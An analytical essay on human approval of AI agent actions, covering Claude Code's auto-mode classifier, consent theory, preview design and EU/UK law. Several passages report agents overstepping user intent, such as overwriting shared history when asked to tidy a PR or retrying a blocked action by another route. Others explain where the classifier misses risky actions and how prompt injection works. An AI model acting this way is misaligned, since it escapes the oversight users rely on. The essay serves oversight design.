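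### Automatic review with a person as fallback

Auto mode also sorts actions by risk, but it usually blocks a risky action instead of asking about it. Actions that only read data and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Most others, including shell commands, go through a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons it through before deciding.

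The second step makes the system usable, but it also lets more unwanted actions through. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second step raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A person who approves a model-written summary, by contrast, sees the agent's explanation but not the tool call.

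In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, a method the user hadn't authorised.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that when someone refuses a request because they object to its whole purpose, an agent that tries another route can seem to be overstepping. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

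Anthropic has tested the classifier much more than this fallback, and reports no figures on how well people review the resulting requests. A user who hasn't seen a prompt for hours may read the next one carefully, or may have lost track of what the agent is doing.

Independent tests of the classifier have had mixed results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier version deliberately vague tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The classifier let most of the unsafe actions through. They stress that this result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the decision difficult. The test does show how much the error rate depends on the task.

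Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the test can't show how much the classifier added. Willison would like independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

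Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The earlier article describes auto mode as a substitute for switching the checks off, but says that someone who carefully reads every request might be worse off with it. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people read every request carefully, at least among those who answer many prompts.

### Giving reasons before approval

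Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object that supervising an automated system wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They therefore want systems to make reviewers think at important moments, even if this makes reviewing slower.

One proposal is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, the user would type what the firm owes Ortega before the payment preview appeared. If the preview then showed $1.50, it would contradict the number the user had just typed. Another proposal is to ask a question when the stakes are high, such as what assumption the approval depends on. When the request is to delete closed accounts, a useful answer would be "that all these accounts are closed", which the owner could then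 check.

The article is a position paper and doesn't include an experiment. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Writing reasons could also become a habit. Someone who has to justify 50 approvals a day will probably start to type "needed for the task", and the log will fill with reasons that nobody thought about. It therefore makes sense to ask for a written reason on only a few requests.

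In a fair test, researchers would plant known errors in approval requests and compare reviewers who have to write a reason with reviewers who have to wait for the same length of time. Without the second group, they couldn't tell whether any improvement came from writing the reason or just from the pause.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors in everyday work to check whether reviewers still catch them, and giving those who miss them a break or retraining. Anthropic's experiment included one planted error per tester. An organisation could plant errors regularly, as long as the harness ensured that the planted actions could never run. The results would be rough at first. If a team caught seven of 50 planted requests, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

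Such tests are a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who feared this might reject anything unusual to protect themselves. They might also mistake a real warning for another test. The team would therefore need to make clear that every suspicious request deserves the same response, whether or not it is a test.

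## When an approval counts as informed consent

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, but few people would say the testers had agreed to what it would have done. Medical ethicists call agreement in this fuller sense informed consent, and have written extensively about what it requires.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent came to dominate clinical practice during the 20th century. It replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best" with the aim of putting patients in charge of their own care. In medical research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential.

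### The elements of informed consent

A definition of informed consent can ask too much or too little. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, point out that nobody could meet a standard of full disclosure and complete understanding, while a standard that any signature meets has no moral significance. They break informed consent down into seven elements, following a textbook by Beauchamp and Childress. Each has a counterpart in an approval request:

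| Element | What it means for an approval request |
| :- | :- |
| Competence | The reviewer can judge this kind of action |
| Voluntariness | The reviewer is free to refuse |
| Disclosure | The preview contains the facts that matter to the decision |
| Recommendation | The reviewer sees what the agent proposes and why |
| Understanding | The reviewer knows what the facts and the proposal mean |
| Decision | The reviewer chooses to go ahead |
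| Authorisation | The reviewer intends the click as permission for this action |

A reviewer's competence to consent depends partly on the preview, because someone who can't read a command may still be able to judge a plain statement of its effects.

Informed consent requires more than disclosure. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* stresses that the person who consents must also understand what they are authorising. People often assume that disclosure is enough. In a 1982 survey of American doctors that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% connected informed consent with a patient giving permission, and only 9% with a patient making a choice. Most thought it meant explaining the patient's condition and the recommended treatment. A developer makes the same mistake by assuming that showing the full arguments in a prompt is enough for consent.

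For Beauchamp and Faden, authorising an action requires more than going along with a proposal. A user who clicks "Yes" to get rid of a window has made a decision of sorts, but hasn't authorised the action.

The term also has a weaker, institutional meaning, in which consent is any approval that is valid under an organisation's rules. An approval can meet either standard without meeting the other. Beauchamp and Faden give the example of a minor who understands a treatment and chooses it responsibly, but whose consent isn't valid under the rules. An intern may know exactly what a folder contains but have no authority to share it. A manager with that authority may click approve without reading, and the harness will still accept the approval.

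Beauchamp and Faden want institutions to judge their rules by the stronger standard, but accept that time and efficiency also count because a hospital has other patients to treat. An agent can make hundreds of calls in one task, so nobody could give fully informed consent to each. The stronger standard makes more sense as a goal for actions that are hard to undo or affect other people.

### Approving for an employer or for other people

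A patient consents to something that will happen to their own body. A user who approves a payment from their own account is in much the same position. An employee who approves an agent's actions at work usually isn't, because most of the gains and losses go to the employer or its customers.

Consent can permit an act that would otherwise violate the rights of the person who gives it, but an employee can't waive a customer's rights in this way. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that has permission to read customer records and to write to a marketing platform. If it moves a customer's data from the records to the platform, the data is put to a new use that nobody explicitly agreed to. A reviewer at the firm could fully understand the transfer and approve it, but the customer still wouldn't have consented.

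Voluntariness also works differently in the workplace. When a firm shares its own files, it needs an employee's judgement rather than her personal consent, and it will only get that judgement if she can refuse a request without getting into trouble for the delay.

The medical standard is a good guide to what a reviewer needs to know and how free they must be to refuse. It can't determine whether the firm has the right to act, which may depend on a contract, a law or the customer's own consent.

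### What a request must disclose

Beauchamp and Faden limit a doctor's duty of disclosure to material information, meaning the risks and benefits that a reasonable patient needs to understand when deciding among the alternatives. A reviewer's main alternatives are to approve or refuse, so the request should contain what a reasonable reviewer needs to compare them.

To judge what approval would do, the reviewer needs to know the action, its target and its main consequence, including who it affects. Since the approval may be a mistake, they also need to know whether anyone can undo the action. The permission may cover more than one action, so the request must state what it covers and how long it lasts. The reviewer also needs to know what happens if they refuse, because someone who thinks refusing will cancel an afternoon's work may approve a step they dislike.

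A permission's scope is often unclear. In another example from ITPro, someone asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent chooses an analysis, writes database queries and may contact an outside system for market data. The person approved the question but not each of these steps. Maurice Sikkink, technology chief at the software company Stormly, argues in the article that asking for consent at every step would make agents almost pointless. He wants the agent to stay within a clearly defined boundary instead. The request could include a sentence that sets this boundary, such as "The agent may read sales data but may not send it outside the company".

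It can also be unclear when a permission ends. ITPro notes that an agent's credentials may still work for hours after someone withdraws the permission behind them. In a system with this delay, the statement "you can stop this at any time" in an approval request is false.

Many real prompts contain much less. Spring AI Community's *Approve a Tool in Chat (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a tutorial for developers, suggests a prompt that names the tool, lists its arguments and asks whether to proceed. A reviewer who can interpret the arguments can tell what the action is and what it targets. The prompt leaves out the action's consequence, whether anyone can undo it, how far the permission extends and what happens if the reviewer refuses.

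### Two requests to share a folder

Suppose a firm that fits kitchens hires an outside designer, Ines Duarte, to make a brochure. An employee tells an agent to get her the drawings she needs. The drawings are in a project folder, and the agent proposes to share the whole folder with her. A poor request might look like this:

```
The agent needs your permission to continue.
Tool: share_folder    Target: Harbour project
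[Continue]  [Not now]
```

An adequate request for the same action could be:

```
Share the folder "Harbour project" outside the company?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to "Get Ines the drawings she needs for the brochure", and the agent proposes sharing 48 files with Ines Duarte (ines@duarte-design.example), a new contact. The preview shows the user that Ines could open and download all 48 files, three of which contain customers' phone numbers. Her access would last until 18 December 2026 and include files added later. The user could remove her access, but not any copies she had made. If the user refuses, the agent will share nothing and continue with the text.

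[Refuse]  [Share only the 6 drawings]  [Share the folder]
```

The poor request names the right tool and the right folder, but the employee can't tell from it that the recipient works outside the company or that the folder contains customers' phone numbers. Its buttons are also vague. "Continue" describes the agent's progress instead of the sharing, and "Not now" suggests the agent will ask again.

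The adequate request offers a third choice, to share only the drawings. This is probably the best answer, because it gives Duarte what the employee asked for without exposing the phone numbers. If the only choices were "yes" and "no", the employee would have to choose between sharing too much and delaying the brochure.

A request to share a lunch menu with a colleague wouldn't need this much detail. What an adequate request includes also depends on what code can detect. A program that searches text for phone numbers would miss those in a photograph of a handwritten order form, so if the folder contained photographs, the preview should include a note that the program hadn't checked them.

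### How design affects the answer

The buttons and timing of a request can influence the reviewer's answer even if the text is good. None of the experiments in the previous section varied the default button or the time limit, so it's unclear how much these affect people who supervise agents.

The return key activates a request's default button. If that button is "Approve" and the request appears while the reviewer is typing something else, the next press of return approves an action they haven't seen. The operator in the Therac-25 accidents also pressed return repeatedly to get through a form. A request to approve an action that's hard to undo should have no default button, or the default should be to refuse.

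A time limit can protect reviewers or pressure them, depending on what happens when it runs out. In the Spring AI Community tutorial, the tool runs only if the user clicks "Approve". If the user closes the window or doesn't answer within two minutes, the software treats the call as declined, so an absent reviewer can't approve anything by accident. But two minutes is too short to read a script or look through 48 files, and a reviewer who doesn't want to lose the agent's work may approve in a hurry. A longer limit, or a button to ask for more time, would reduce the pressure while still treating no answer as a refusal.

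Silence is poor evidence of agreement, because it looks the same whether the reviewer agrees, is undecided or hasn't seen the request. Beauchamp and Faden likewise deny that a patient's silence after a disclosure could amount to informed consent. A message such as "I'll share this folder in ten minutes unless you object" therefore doesn't obtain consent. Delayed sending is different because the user has already approved the email.

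Treating silence as refusal can also do harm. If an agent asks to renew a firm's insurance on the last possible day and nobody answers, the firm loses its cover. It's better to ask earlier, or to have someone decide in advance what the agent may do if it gets no answer. That decision is an allow rule, and the person who makes it needs the same information about what it permits as any other reviewer.

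Silence and refusal should both block the action, but the harness should record them separately. If the harness reports a refusal to the model when the user was only away, the model may give up a step the user wanted. The agent can reasonably ask once more after a timeout, but after a refusal it should ask again only if something relevant has changed.

Repeated requests make a reviewer more likely to approve an action by accident or out of fatigue. If a reviewer who objects to an action has a 10% chance of approving it each time the request appears, the chance of at least one approval in five requests is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. The Spring AI Community tutorial tries to prevent this by telling the model not to retry a declined call. The harness should also block retries. Matching the exact arguments isn't enough, because an agent could request to share the same folder until 19 December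 instead of 18 December. A block on sharing that folder with anyone outside the company would cover both requests.

One click can reasonably approve many actions if they are alike and the reviewer sees their combined effect, as with "Send this invitation to 30 colleagues." "Approve all 12 pending actions" is much worse if 11 are calendar entries and one shares the folder with Duarte. The harness could group the calendar entries and request separate approval to share the folder.

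### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This class would usually include an assistant that screens job applicants, but not one that shares folders. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports agreement on an amending law under which the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

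Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider can build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

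- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

If a high-risk system relies on approval requests for its oversight, these duties affect how the preview should be designed. Reviewers need readable labels as well as exact values to interpret the output, and they need to see what the action will affect so that they can notice unexpected behaviour. A "Refuse" button lets them reject one action, but they may also need a way to stop an agent that is halfway through 40 others.

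Article 14 doesn't require approval for each action or list what a preview must contain. It sets no reading time or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires only that people be able to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in a training course might satisfy the wording, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness may not change how people behave.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with an exception for some law enforcement and border uses. Separate checks are important because reviewers can share a mistake. Three people at Citibank checked the Revlon payment, but they all misunderstood the software in the same way.

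### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Most agent actions have no such effects, but cancelling someone's benefits would, and rejecting a job application could.

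A reviewer's approval can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer has a real influence on the decision. Under EU regulators' guidance, organisations can't avoid the article by faking human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended the UK GDPR to define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions aren't entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Clicking "Approve" without reading the preview would probably meet the intelligence services' test, but not the UK GDPR's.

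The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed their managers made the decisions and the software only helped. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, many of the decisions were solely automated.

In an ICO case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and their red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In another example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, and can also consult their CVs, before deciding, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

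An agent that asked "Reject 60 low-scoring candidates?" would invite the same kind of rubber-stamping. To avoid this, the preview would have to make each candidate's answers available and let the manager change individual decisions. The manager would also have to use the preview, because the ICO judges what people do as well as what the screen allows. According to the ICO, helping to design the scoring system doesn't count as involvement in the later decisions. By the same reasoning, a manager who wrote an allow rule for rejections wouldn't be meaningfully involved in each one.

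Under the test, a glance at each candidate isn't enough and a full review is, but the examples don't settle whether half a minute would be. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance that will inform a statutory code of practice, will provide more detail. The UK government can also define by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

UK employers may also make solely automated decisions, but they must tell candidates about them and let candidates comment, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system, in force since 5 February 2026.

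The EU has considered changing Article 22, but the existing article applies until the EU adopts a change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

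### Who is responsible for an approved mistake

Suppose the employee approves the poor request, and the designer receives customers' phone numbers. The log shows that the employee approved the sharing, but the request didn't mention the phone numbers. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people in this position often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

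One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on incorrect information from a badly designed control room.

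A feature that Tesla proposed in 2015 is closer to an approval request. The self-driving software would choose to change lanes, but the driver would have to "sign off" by clicking the turn signal before the car did so.

The Therac-25 accidents are her counterexample, because the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the operator's only way to know that the machine had malfunctioned. An agent's approval log could easily shift blame to the reviewer instead, because it can provide a name within minutes, while finding out what the preview left out may take weeks.

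There is also a good case for naming an approver. A customer whose phone number has leaked needs someone who can explain the decision and put it right. Without a named approver, the firm can blame the agent, the agent's developer can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the firm's settings. A reviewer may also read more carefully if their name is on the decision. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

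The case for holding a named person responsible doesn't require that person to be the one who clicked. The firm could also name the manager who chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how many requests each employee would handle. The employee could still have to explain why she approved the sharing, without being blamed for facts the request left out.

It is fair to hold a reviewer partly responsible for a problem if a careful person with the same preview, training and time could have noticed it. The employee couldn't have learned about the phone numbers from the preview in the poor request, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed or chose that preview. She could have learned about them from the adequate request, so she should bear some responsibility in that case. If it was her ninetieth request that afternoon, the manager who set the workload should bear more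 than she does.

This is a moral test, and a court might divide the loss differently. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and Article 14 places duties on companies but doesn't settle what an individual approver owes after a mistake. To apply the test, an investigator needs to know what the preview showed, how long the employee had to answer, and how many other requests she was handling.
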